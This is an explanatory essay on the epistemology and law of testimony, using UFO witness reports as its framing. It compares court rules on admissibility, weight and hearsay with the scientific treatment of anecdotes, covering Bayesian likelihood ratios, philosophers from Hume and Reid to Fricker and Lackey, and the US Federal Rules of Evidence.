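# Why personal testimony counts in court but is often dismissed elsewhere

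## The complaint of a double standard, and the terms needed to judge it

Testimony is a statement that a person offers as a reason to believe its content. A witness who tells a jury that she saw the defendant take a car gives testimony, and so does a patient who tells a doctor that a new pill caused a rash. People depend on testimony for most of what they know about the past and distant places. Courts in many legal systems may convict on the word of one witness they believe, while researchers and doctors often set aside a sincere first-hand account as an anecdote, a story about a single case. Two fields study this difference. Epistemology is the part of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, and the law of evidence governs what a court may hear and how the court may use it.

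Some people think this is a double standard, meaning that more evidence is demanded in one case than in the other without a relevant difference between the claims to justify it. They often make this complaint about reports of unidentified flying objects. *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously* (Kluger, 2026) describes how the US government has released more than 450 official reports since May 2026, some from the mid-20th century, and how the White House has set up a scientific council on the subject. In one report from 1948, two brothers aged 10 and 8 told an FBI agent that a grey disc had landed in their yard in Minnesota, and the agent noted a dent in the ground about two feet across. The boys' account is testimony, and the dent is corroboration, which is support for a witness's account from another source.

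In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson objected to sceptics who declare all testimony about UFOs invalid without looking at the details. He put the chance that a random person tries to kill another particular person in a given hour at less than one in a trillion, yet courts still hear accusations of attempted murder and accept personal testimony as an important part of the case.

Michael Bohlander, a law professor at Durham, was a judge in Germany from 1991 to 2004. In *Alien Encounter Narratives in a Forensic Environment* (2024), he points out that one witness may be enough to send a defendant to prison for life, yet most scientists in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, disregard accounts of alien encounters that nobody can repeat or confirm with an instrument. He calls this choice biased and illogical.

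Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, hears from people with such accounts nearly every day. He generally dismisses what they say, though he does not think they are lying, since most sound sincere. In *UFO believers got one thing right*, Shostak (2018) writes that witness testimony "isn't terribly reliable in criminal court cases" and is even less useful for science. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson responded similarly to a congressional hearing on UFOs. In *Neil deGrasse Tyson on Recent UFO Hearing*, he ranks eyewitness testimony among the lowest forms of evidence one can bring to a scientific conference, and finds it odd that courts rate it so highly. Both suspect that the courts are too trusting, whereas Bohlander concludes from the same difference that the scientists are too strict.

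### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

A court decides separately whether testimony may be heard, how much weight to give it, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough to act on. Both sides treat these three decisions as one, as though a court gave testimony a single grade and a laboratory gave it a lower one.

Evidence is admissible if a court may hear it at all. *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), in the U.S. Code, sets a very low starting threshold for US federal courts by treating evidence as relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The committee that drafted the rule explained the low threshold with a lawyers' saying, "A brick is not a wall", meaning that no single item has to prove the case. Other rules exclude some relevant evidence. A judge may exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted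 time substantially outweighs its value. The rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove that their content is true. A court may therefore exclude useful evidence while admitting weak evidence.

Weight is how much a piece of evidence should change belief once it has been heard. Admitting evidence does not determine its weight, so jurors may listen to a witness for an hour and believe none of the testimony.

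Sufficiency is whether all the evidence together supports a finding. To judge it, the court applies a standard of proof, which sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the court may act on it as true. People, including lawyers, confuse sufficiency with admissibility. In a case that the Hawaii State Legislature quotes in the commentary to its evidence rules, a party argued that evidence too weak to establish a fact on its own should not be admitted. The court rejected the argument, holding that sufficiency is judged only after all the evidence is in.

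How much evidence is enough also depends on what the decision is for. Frederick Schauer, a scholar of evidence law, told the University of Virginia School of Law that even weak evidence is evidence, and that it can suffice for some decisions, depending on what is at stake. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a doctor choosing an experimental drug for a patient with no other remedy may reasonably settle for much less. Bohlander observes that judges, unlike academics, cannot leave a question open. If neither side persuades the judge, the burden of proof determines which side loses.

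Much of the quarrel is between people who are answering different questions. Bohlander's single witness is an example of sufficiency, since the court has heard her, tested her account and believed it. Bohlander compares this with scientists' practice of disregarding a whole class of accounts without looking at who gave them, which is closer to a rule of admissibility. Hanson disputes the idea that testimony about UFOs has no weight. Shostak's remarks are partly about weight and partly about use, since a researcher can do little with a report of a ghost at the mall unless the ghost appears regularly. Anyone who wants to show a double standard has to compare like with like. One witness can be enough in a trial for theft without being enough for every claim, and a report that falls far short of proof may still have some weight.

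### Likelihood ratios and the odds form of Bayes' theorem

Weight is the easiest of the three to define exactly. The likelihood ratio measures it, and is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is equally likely either way and should not change belief. In the broadest sense of the word, evidence is anything with a ratio other than 1.

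The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. A criminal left type A blood at the scene, and the accused has type A blood. If the accused is guilty, the blood at the scene is certain to be type A. If he is innocent, the chance that it would be type A is the share of possible suspects who have that type. If half have it, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. If a quarter have it, the ratio is 4, and the match is stronger evidence.

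The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows what to do with the ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a claim are how likely it is compared with its rivals before considering the evidence in question, and the posterior odds are how likely it is afterwards.

Suppose someone takes a company car from a locked yard at night. Ten employees have keys, and nothing yet points to one of them more than another, so the prior odds that one of them, Gray, took the car are 1 to 9. A night porter now says she saw Gray drive it out. Assume she would say this with probability 0.8 if Gray took the car, since she might have been looking elsewhere, and with probability 0.04 if a different employee took it, since she might have mistaken the driver or might dislike Gray. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.04, which is 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 9, a probability of about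 69 per cent.

Whether 69 per cent is enough is a question of sufficiency, which the arithmetic cannot settle. On the usual probabilistic reading, a civil court needs a probability above one half, so the company could win a claim against Gray for the cost of the car. Judges decline to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but writers on the subject commonly assume 0.9 or 0.95, so on either figure a criminal court should acquit. If a petrol receipt from Gray's desk has a likelihood ratio of 10, and that ratio does not depend on what the porter said, adding the receipt raises the odds to 200 to 9, or about 96 per cent. The porter's word has the same weight as before, but the combined evidence now meets the criminal standard on either figure.

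A sincere account is nearly always evidence in this broad sense, because people are usually at least a little more likely to report an event if it happened. Calling an account "only an anecdote" can be a fair remark about its weight or sufficiency, but calling it "no evidence at all" is almost always wrong. Sincerity does less for an account than its defenders may hope, though, because the bottom half of the ratio includes honest mistakes as well as lies. Shostak can consistently believe that the callers are sincere and give their reports little weight.

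Legal scholars disagree about how far this mathematics describes what courts do. For most evidence nobody has the figures, and the porter's 0.8 and 0.04 are invented. Even where figures exist, someone must choose which population to take them from. The share of people with type A blood, for example, may differ between a town and the airport beside it. The legal scholar Ronald Allen raises a further objection with the example of an accused man who drove to a certain town on the day of a murder. The prosecution says he went to commit it, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its likelihood ratio seems to be 1, yet a court would certainly hear about it. One reply is that courts also admit evidence for other reasons, such as to help the rest of the story make sense. The critics have a strong case against using the formula to calculate the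 correct verdict, but they accept that formal models can be useful. This report uses the formula only to keep the strength of a piece of evidence separate from the prior odds and from the decision.

### Rational, legal and scientific evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, suggests why courts and scientists might both refuse evidence that a sensible person would believe. Yudkowsky (2007), *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, opens with an example in which a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's organised crime. You would be foolish to insult Wilkinsen, because the commissioner is much more likely to say this about a real crime boss than about anyone else. The statement therefore has a high likelihood ratio, and Yudkowsky calls it rational evidence. It is not legal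 evidence, because a court will not imprison Wilkinsen on the commissioner's say-so, though it would listen to what the commissioner personally saw on a particular night.

Yudkowsky attributes the stricter legal rule to the need to limit power. If a commissioner's word could put people in prison, the practice might at first catch many crime bosses and few innocent people. Over time, the real bosses would hide more carefully, and the power to jail by accusation would attract people who wanted to abuse it. Both changes would lower the likelihood ratio. If a commissioner at first named 60 per cent of real bosses and 1 per cent of the innocent people who come under suspicion, the ratio would be 60. If those figures shifted to 30 per cent and 5 per cent, it would fall to 6, even though the commissioner's words were the same. One reader of the essay commented similarly that a statement's believability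 depends partly on its legal effect. Another replied that a courtroom also makes lying riskier, since a false witness could be charged with perjury and has to explain how he knows.

The argument is much older than the essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, who warned in 1872 that admitting hearsay would "open a wide door to fraud". Stephen also thought that a policeman preparing a case would be negligent to ignore hearsay, which is more or less Yudkowsky's distinction between rational and legal evidence. Fixed rules of exclusion plausibly prevent more errors than they cause, but nobody has strong empirical evidence that they do.

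A legal system can also guard against abuse by admitting testimony but not convicting on it alone. Ireland admits something very close to the commissioner's statement. Under the *Offences Against the State (Amendment) Act, 1972*, when a police officer of at least the rank of chief superintendent testifies to a belief that the accused belonged to an unlawful organisation, that statement is evidence of membership. Thomas Redmond, who had been convicted of IRA membership, challenged the rule and lost in the Irish Supreme Court. According to Irish Legal News' *Admissibility of Garda Chief Superintendent’s belief of man’s IRA membership as evidence*, the judges held that the officer's belief has no special status. The defence may cross-examine the officer, and the trial court may reject the belief. The Act does not require corroboration, but courts have developed a practice of not convicting on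 belief alone, and in Redmond's case forensic evidence linked him to weapons. The Supreme Court confined its approval to this exceptional setting, in which an insider who gave evidence would probably be murdered. For Northern Ireland, the UK Parliament wrote the limit into statute. Under *Part VII Northern Ireland* (2000), a superintendent's opinion was admissible, but nobody could be convicted solely on that basis.

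Yudkowsky begins his account of science by stating that he is wearing white socks at 8:33 p.m. on August 18, 2007. A reader has good reason to believe this, and Yudkowsky could testify to it in court. *Rational Evidence*, a later reference entry by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, adds that the reader could not. The reader could testify that Yudkowsky claimed to be wearing white socks, but using that claim to prove their colour would be hearsay. Whoever testifies, the colour is not scientific knowledge, because no experiment would let anyone else check it. Science, for Yudkowsky, consists of generalisations that people can test for themselves without trusting an authority. This also excludes the existence of Alexander the Great, which we believe in because of writers such as Plutarch. Yudkowsky presents these limits as practical choices that protect an especially reliable pool of beliefs. They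 do not determine what a reasonable person should think about Alexander or the socks.

One reader objected that the definition excludes too much. Astronomers publish papers on individual supernovae, exploding stars that nobody can make explode again, and by Yudkowsky's test those papers would seem not to be science. Yudkowsky replied that the data are scientific evidence because astronomers can use them to build generalisations about supernovae, while the fact that a certain telescope recorded a certain explosion is a historical truth. This saves the definition, but it also means that science routinely uses records of single, unrepeatable events, so a report of a sighting can't be dismissed on the grounds of unrepeatability alone. The reply also reveals a mismatch in the comparison with courts. Yudkowsky's legal evidence concerns admissibility, or which items a court may hear, while his scientific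 knowledge concerns which conclusions qualify for the protected pool, which is much closer to sufficiency.

The supernova example also separates two kinds of claim that the complaint tends to mix. A particular claim is about one event, such as that this man took the car, while a general claim is about a pattern, such as that this drug causes rashes. A criminal court mostly needs to decide particular claims, and a person who was there may be the best source available. A researcher who wants to know what a drug does to patients in general needs more than one patient's account, even if every word of it is true.

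## Why another person's word is evidence at all

People seldom calculate a likelihood ratio before they accept a statement. They believe strangers about things they have not checked, and usually nobody thinks them foolish for it. Philosophers of both main schools accept that people gain knowledge this way, but they disagree, as Gelfert explains in *Testimony* (2018), about how and when it happens.

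Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar town asks a stranger the way to the railway station. She points to the north road, and he believes her. Most people would call his belief justified, meaning that he has good enough grounds for it, even if she turns out to be wrong. Reductionists think these grounds come down to other sources of knowledge: what he has seen, what he remembers and what he can infer from both. Non-reductionists think that being told something is a source of justification in its own right, much as seeing something is.

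### Hume's account and Coady's objection

Reductionists trace their view to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) is famous for arguing against belief in reports of miracles, but the argument rests on a general theory of testimony. Hume writes that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Yet he sees nothing special in the link between a report and a fact. People expect reports to match the facts because reports usually have, just as they expect fire to burn wood because it always has. Experience has taught them that memory is fairly dependable, that most people incline towards the truth, and that liars feel shame when caught. Hume thinks that without those lessons, nobody would have any reason to trust testimony.

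The visitor has often asked strangers the way, and he remembers that about nine in ten were right. He assumes that the mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong roads. Before the woman answers, each road is equally likely, so the prior odds on the north road are 1 to 3. She would point north with probability 0.9 if the station were there, and about 0.033 if it were on one of the other roads. The likelihood ratio is therefore 27, and the posterior odds are 27 to 3, a probability of 90 per cent. On Hume's account, the 0.9 has to come from experience, because her pointing alone doesn't supply it.

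Modern reductionists have turned this into a condition on justified belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The listener must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason to think the testimony is false or unlikely to be true, and it is undefeated if nothing else the listener knows cancels it. Global reductionists add that the positive reasons must show that testimony in general is reliable.

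The philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked the global version in 1992. Hume says that our trust comes from "our observation". If that includes what other people have observed, the visitor knows about most of it only because they told him, and the argument is circular. He could check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, but eventually he must either take somebody's word or go on checking for ever. If it includes only what the visitor himself has observed, it covers far too little, since nobody has personally confirmed more than a small part of what they have heard about history or medicine. Even the obvious ways of checking involve testimony. According to a lecture in the Gifford Archives, a traveller who follows signposts is relying on testimony, and so is one who uses a map. Someone who measures a length with a ruler is relying on the manufacturer's word.

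Coady's argument is strong against anyone who hopes to justify testimony all at once. It is weaker against the visitor's belief about directions, because he tests directions whenever he follows them and sees whether they lead to the station. Critics of the global version also doubt that testimony in general has a single level of reliability. Most people are excellent sources on what music they like but much worse ones on politics. Hume may have agreed. He wrote that testimony amounts to proof or only to probability depending on how consistently a particular kind of report has gone with a particular kind of fact.

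### Reid and Burge on trust by default

Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that we start by trusting others and that experience only limits that trust. In a 1764 passage in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two natural tendencies. The principle of veracity is a tendency to tell the truth. It operates even in great liars, who by Reid's estimate tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He compares lying to taking medicine, which people do only for some end they cannot reach otherwise. The principle of credulity is the matching tendency to believe what others say.

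Reid's best argument for the second principle is that children believe almost everything they are told until they meet with deceit. If people learned to trust testimony by reasoning from experience, as Hume supposed, babies would believe nothing and people would become more trusting as they gained experience. Children could not learn to talk without this early trust, because a child who is learning what "cup" means must already expect people to keep using the word for the same thing.

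This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but it does not show that the trust is justified, since children also believe false things they are told. Reid answers that people's tendency to believe others is accompanied by a tendency to tell the truth. Believing people therefore mostly produces true beliefs, and the listener does not have to establish that people are mostly truthful before believing them. He adds that anyone who waited for reasons to believe would be unable to find them for "the thousandth part" of what other people say.

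Non-reductionists today describe this as a presumptive right to believe what a speaker says unless the listener has an "undefeated defeater", meaning a reason for doubt that has not itself been answered. The visitor at the bus stop only needs to understand the woman and have no reason to doubt her, which is roughly how people behave in that situation.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave the most ambitious defence of this default in 1993. His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) reconstructs his argument. An intelligible statement is a sign that its source is a rational being, and a rational being has perception, memory and reasoning that work well enough to give it mostly true beliefs. An intelligible statement is therefore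 a sign of truth, and the visitor may accept it without any evidence about the townspeople's habits.

Burge himself noticed an obvious gap in the argument, which is that lying can be perfectly rational. He replies that one function of reason is to present the truth whatever the speaker's interests are, so a liar uses reason against that function even when the lie benefits them. A listener may presume that a speaker is not doing this until something suggests otherwise.

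Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that the nature of reason can support it. A thing can have a function and usually fail to perform it. A rabbit's danger detectors may give mostly false alarms and still catch enough real danger to keep rabbits alive. Much of what people tell each other also starts with perception, and Burge no longer holds that perception must be reliable in normal conditions. Graham's most damaging doubt seems to be that reason could have the function of reaching the truth without having the function of passing it on to other people. If reason lacks that second function, the visitor's entitlement has to rest on how people in fact treat one another. Default trust might then be sound at a bus stop but not in places where people have more to gain by misleading a listener.

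### Fricker's case for monitoring the speaker

A common complaint about default trust is that it permits too many beliefs. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, but he also has no idea whether aliens use notebooks for diaries or for jokes, so believing it would be irrational. Yet the presumptive right to believe testimony seems to allow him to believe it.

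Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She disputes the argument that, since people learn from testimony and generally have no independent way to confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy, they must be entitled to believe without confirmation. Fricker denies that such confirmation is generally unavailable. As Michaelian (2010) explains, she requires the listener to establish only that this speaker is trustworthy on this occasion, not that testimony in general is trustworthy. This position, called local reductionism, avoids Coady's circle because it does not require a judgment about testimony as a whole.

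Fricker asks only that the visitor watch the woman for signs that she is joking or guessing, and be ready to withhold belief if he sees any. Most people do something like this without noticing. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses directions from a stranger as its standard case of a listener who knows nothing about the speaker, but concedes that even here the listener is likely to see quickly whether she comes from the area.

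Critics reply that such clues are too weak to justify the belief on their own. Even in a foreign country where he cannot tell a local from a tourist, the visitor still seems entitled to believe the answer. Defenders of local reductionism say that the context helps, even if he knows little about the woman. For instance, she was waiting for a local bus and had nothing to gain by misdirecting him. Small children are a harder case, since a three-year-old cannot assess her parents' reliability and yet learns from them constantly. Fricker later accepted that children may trust by default while growing up, but kept the requirement for adults.

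Michaelian objects that listeners who monitor speakers do no better than listeners who trust blindly, citing psychologists' findings that people are bad at telling when someone is lying. If so, monitoring cannot supply the positive reasons that Fricker wants from it. But the research is about detecting lies, and much of what the visitor notices bears on whether the woman knows the town. People may be fair judges of that even if they are poor judges of honesty.

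### Learning from a speaker who does not believe it

People can apparently learn something from a speaker who does not know it, contrary to the natural assumption that testimony only passes on knowledge the speaker has. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She still tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because the lesson requires it. The children believe her and seem to know it, though she does not.

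The same thing could happen to the visitor. Suppose he asks at the tourist office, and the clerk reads from the council's leaflet that the station is on the north road. The clerk has privately convinced himself that the leaflet is wrong, but he reads it out because that is his job. The leaflet is correct, so the visitor now knows where the station is, even though the clerk doesn't believe it.

Lackey also describes the opposite failure. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Quinn arguably still does not know it, because he would have believed Kevin just as firmly despite overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking. Similarly, a visitor who would have believed the woman at the bus stop even if she had pointed into the river arguably does not gain knowledge from her answer.

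Lackey concludes that the speaker's statement must be reliable, whether or not she believes it, and that the listener needs at least enough reason that trusting her is not irrational. If Lackey is right, a speaker can be a good source without being sincere. Sincerity is not enough either, since Shostak's callers can mean what they say and still be poor sources.

### The assurance view

The explanation so far treats the woman's answer like an instrument reading, which the visitor may trust because instruments of that sort are usually right. Some philosophers think this misses what happens when one person tells another something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. On this view, called the assurance view, telling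 resembles promising, and the listener believes the speaker, not just what she said.

Boyer (2019), in *La parole donnée*, a review of Moran's later book on the subject, uses Antonioni's film *Blow-Up* to contrast a photograph with a person's word. In the film, a photographer enlarges a picture he took in a park and discovers that he has photographed a murder by accident. A court could treat the picture as independent proof of the killing, whatever he had meant to photograph, but nobody can give their word by accident. Supporters of the assurance view use this difference to argue that an assurance cannot be just one more piece of evidence. They argue that a fingerprint counts as evidence regardless of what anyone intended, whereas an assurance counts only because the speaker meant it to. The philosopher Philip Nickel notes how far this is from Hume's view, in which the listener weighs a statement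 like any other sign.

Edward Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005). When a woman tells a visitor that the station is to the north, she intends him to gain a reason to believe it, and to gain that reason by recognising her intention. Reid had a similar thought long before. In a passage that Early Modern Texts publishes in modernised English, he separates testimony from judgment, using the example of a witness who answers a judge's question about an event she saw. A person can judge in silence, but testimony is a social act and needs somebody to receive it.

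The view identifies a real difference between the woman at the bus stop and a weathercock that happened to point the same way. If the north road leads to a gravel pit, the visitor may complain to the woman, but he would have no such complaint against the weathercock. Graham's review of Moran's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts this right of complaint at the center of the account. This right also helps explain why a court wants a witness to appear in person, since only a person can answer for a statement.

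But the visitor's right to complain if the woman is wrong does not make it any more likely that the station is where she says it is. Suppose a man on the next bench overhears the conversation. The woman was not talking to him and gave him no assurance. Still, he has heard the same words and knows exactly as much about her as the visitor does. Lackey, who devised the original eavesdropper case, asks whether the visitor's belief is any better supported than the eavesdropper's, and it is hard to see how it could be. Moran accepts that the value of an assurance depends on whether the speaker is trustworthy and in a position to know. But those same qualities would make her words good evidence for the eavesdropper too. Reid also saw the difficulty. He remarked that nobody would take "a man's own word for his honesty", because relying on a promise already assumes that the person making it is truthful.

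Young children are a further problem for the view. Hinchman's definition requires the listener to have beliefs about what the speaker intends the listener to believe. Developmental psychologists find that most children cannot form such beliefs until they are five or six, yet children learn from their parents well before then.

An assurance can affect the probability indirectly, by creating consequences for saying something false. If the woman will meet the visitor again at dinner, she has more reason to be careful and is less likely to point north without good grounds. The assurance then raises the likelihood ratio, and the eavesdropper benefits as much as the visitor. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, however solemnly she gives her word.

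### How trust is defeated

Defeaters work in two ways. Suppose the woman mentions that she arrived in town an hour ago and was only guessing. Her admission removes the link between her word and the truth, without giving the visitor any reason to think that the station is somewhere else. Epistemologists call this an undercutting defeater. She would now be as likely to point north wherever the station was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 27, and the probability that the station is to the north goes back to 25 per cent.

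Suppose instead that she has lived in the town all her life, but a map on the wall shows the station on the east road. The map is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that what she said is false. If maps of this kind are right 99 times in 100, with their errors also spread evenly and unrelated to hers, the east road now has a probability of about 91 per cent and the north road about 8. The map outweighs her word, but her word still counts as evidence. The visitor should be a little less sure of the map than if he had only the map to go on, when the probability of the east road would have been 99 per cent.

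The visitor then notices that the map dates from before the station moved. The map no longer gives him a reason to doubt the woman, so he believes her again.

Reductionists and non-reductionists agree about all of this. A reductionist says that the visitor loses his positive reason when he learns that she was guessing, and a non-reductionist says that he gains a defeater, but both tell him to ask someone else. They disagree when the listener knows nothing either way, as with the alien notebook. Much of the argument over UFO witnesses is about such cases. If Hume and Fricker are right, a sceptic may decline to believe a report just because he has no grounds for thinking it reliable, whereas if Reid and Burge are right, he has to give a reason for doubting it.

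Sceptics usually have a reason, and it tends to concern the kind of claim more than the person making it. Hume gives the example of gossip about marriages in country places and provincial towns, where two young people of similar standing could not meet twice before the whole neighbourhood said they were engaged. People enjoyed passing on the news, so a sensible person waited for better evidence, even when the neighbours were reliable about everything else. This kind of doubt can be entirely fair, but it depends on a record of how such reports turn out. Facts about a particular witness can also outweigh it, for example if the witness is the bride's mother.

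Default trust rarely applies in court. Nick Byrd, who applies the Acceptance Principle to accusations of sexual harassment, points out that the entitlement to trust someone's word lapses when another person's testimony contradicts it. In a contested trial this nearly always happens, if only because the accused disputes the accusation. Unlike the visitor at the bus stop, a court that convicts on one witness therefore needs reasons for believing her and disbelieving him. Hume and Reid give much the same advice on what to look for. Hume tells the listener to consider how many witnesses there are, their character, whether they stand to gain, and whether they hesitate or protest too much. Reid adds the question of whether they could have colluded. He thought that such reasons could give testimony "an irresistible strength", compared with which the natural authority of a person's word is "very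 inconsiderable".

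## What a court lets a witness say, and when one witness is enough

A judge decides what jurors may hear before they consider whom to believe. The judge rules on testimony almost sentence by sentence, so a witness may be allowed to say one thing but not the next, even if both are true and people outside the courtroom would want to know them.

Suppose prosecutors charge Gray with stealing the company car, and the night porter testifies. She has already told her sister that at about two in the morning Gray crossed the yard, got into the car and drove it out of the gate. She said he was drunk and was obviously stealing it. She also said that, according to the cleaner, he boasted about it the next day, that he once took a van from another employer, and that he is unkind to his wife. Her sister found this persuasive, as most people would. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply to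 US federal trials, the jury would hear only part of it.

### Relevance and character

The court would first exclude the remark about how Gray treats his wife, because it has no bearing on who took the car or whether he had permission. The low threshold in Rule 401 applies only to facts that matter under the law that governs the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rape trial in which the alleged victim is a minor. Her behaviour might make it more probable that she consented, but the court will not hear evidence about it because a minor's consent makes no legal difference.

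The sister reasons that a man who took a van is more likely to have taken the company car, and she is probably right, but Rule 404 forbids the argument. The prosecution may not use an earlier wrong to argue that Gray has a bad character and therefore probably took the car. Jurors might give the van too much weight, or might punish Gray for it whatever they thought about the car. The rule excludes only this reasoning, so the prosecution could still use the earlier theft to prove something else. For example, if Gray had disabled the van's tracking device in an unusual way, and whoever took the company car had done the same, the prosecution could offer the earlier theft as evidence of identity. The judge would then weigh its value as evidence against the danger of prejudice under Rule 403, which favors admitting evidence.

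Apart from such prohibitions, the law gives judges little guidance on what is relevant. The American scholar James Bradley Thayer argued in 1898 that it leaves the question to "logic and general experience". John Henry Wigmore, another leading American evidence scholar of the period, wanted courts to set a higher standard than ordinary reasoning does, because jurors might overestimate weak evidence. His critics answered that a judge can refuse to spend time on weak evidence without calling it irrelevant. Most lawyers now side with Thayer. If they are right, courts have no special theory of what makes testimony evidence. They judge relevance by the same common sense as the porter's sister, then exclude some of the relevant evidence.

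### Who may testify

A court would readily accept the porter as a witness. Under Rule 601, every person is competent to testify unless another rule makes an exception, and the main exceptions are the judge and jurors in the same trial. Even a young child may testify. The usual test, according to teaching notes from Indiana University, is whether the child can observe, remember and describe the events and feels a moral obligation to tell the truth. The Minnesota brothers who reported the grey disc, aged 10 and 8, might well have passed it.

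English and American courts once refused to hear testimony from many of the people who knew most about a case. The common law barred the parties to a lawsuit, and anyone with a financial stake in the result, from testifying because judges assumed that such people would be tempted to lie. If a farmer sued his neighbour over the price of a horse, neither man could testify about what they had agreed, even if nobody else had been there. Defendants in criminal trials could speak to the jury, but not under oath.

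The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked these exclusions in the 1820s, and legislatures gradually removed them. The British Parliament lifted the bar on interested witnesses in 1843 and the bar on parties to most civil cases in 1851, but it did not let defendants testify in all criminal trials until 1898. Connecticut let parties testify in civil cases in the late 1840s, and in 1864 Maine became the first state to let criminal defendants generally give sworn evidence. Georgia did not do so until the 1960s. The reformers accepted that people with an interest in the result sometimes lie, but they argued that a jury could hear such witnesses and take their interest into account, and that silencing everyone with a stake defeated many honest claims.

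After the change, courts decided how much weight to give such testimony instead of excluding it, and Bohlander wants something similar for people who report alien encounters. The history supports him to the extent that courts found a blanket bar of this kind too crude. But a court has a duty to hear the parties and decide between them, while a radio astronomer has no such duty to everyone who calls with a report.

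### Personal knowledge and hearsay

The U.S. Code's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* allows a witness to testify only about matters of which she has personal knowledge. The drafting committee's note connects this requirement to the common law's insistence on "the most reliable sources of information". If a fact can be perceived by the senses, the witness must have had the chance to perceive it and must have done so.

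The porter can easily meet the requirement of first-hand knowledge by saying that she was at the window. vLex's *§ 23.04 Key Points* explains that the judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find that she had such knowledge, and the jury decides whether she did. If she had instead slept through the whole thing, and in the morning found an empty parking space and Gray asleep in the canteen with the car keys in his hand, she could describe the space, the keys and Gray. She could not testify that he took the car, though her sister would have readily accepted that conclusion.

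The problem with the cleaner's story is hearsay. The porter has personal knowledge that the cleaner spoke to her, because she heard the words, but the cleaner said them outside court and the prosecution wants the jury to believe them. Her story also contains a second statement, Gray's boast. The boast would not be an obstacle, because the rules do not count a party's own words as hearsay when the other side offers them against him. If the cleaner came to court, she could repeat the boast herself, but the porter cannot repeat it for her.

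The same words may be admissible for another purpose. If the cleaner had shouted that the yard was on fire, the porter could repeat this in court to explain why she ran to the window, because nobody would be using the words to prove that there was a fire.

People rely on hearsay in daily life, and the rules of evidence admit a good deal of it through exceptions. A court may hear what someone said under the stress of a startling event, or while watching something happen. It may hear what a patient told a doctor about symptoms and their general cause, if the information was pertinent to diagnosis or treatment. In a homicide trial, it may hear what a dying person said about the cause of death, if the speaker believed death was near. Other exceptions cover business records, family Bibles and inscriptions on urns. A judge may also admit a statement that fits none of the listed exceptions if it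 has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and is better evidence on the point than anything else the party offering it could reasonably get.

If someone proved that the 1948 report on the grey disc was genuine, a court could probably admit the FBI agent's note of a dent in the ground, because one hearsay exception covers statements in documents from before 1998. What the brothers told the agent is a second layer of hearsay, which needs its own exception. Their lawyer might argue that the boys were still under the stress of what they had seen when they spoke to the agent. If too much time had passed for that, a court might well admit the agent's note about the dent but exclude the brothers' account of the disc.

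The hearsay rule has recently become a little narrower. Suppose the porter told the police on the night of the theft that she never saw the driver's face. Before this change, federal jurors could usually treat that statement as a reason to doubt her evidence in court, but not as proof that the face was hidden. They could use it as proof only if she had made it under penalty of perjury, for example at an earlier hearing. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition, with effect from 1 December. The reason, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), is that the witness is in court, where the lawyers can question her about both versions while the jury watches. Judges will also no longer have to give jurors an instruction that many people would find baffling.

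Bentham would have gone much further and had courts hear all relevant evidence unless it was superfluous or would cause too much delay, expense or vexation. The usual reply is that the opponent cannot cross-examine someone who is not there. The evidence scholar Dale Nance adds that the hearsay rule gives lawyers a reason to find the best evidence they can. A prosecutor who cannot use the porter's account of what the cleaner said has to call the cleaner. This is convincing when the cleaner can testify. If she has died, the court may lose her evidence, which is why several of the exceptions apply only when the speaker is unavailable. Outside court, a researcher with a second-hand report has just as much reason to look for the first-hand one, but can still use the report if nothing better turns up.

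### The line between perceiving and inferring

The porter may say that Gray crossed the yard and drove the car away. Whether she may say that he was drunk or stealing depends on Rule 701, which limits opinions from witnesses who are not experts. The opinion must be rationally based on what the witness perceived, help the jury, and not depend on scientific or other specialised knowledge.

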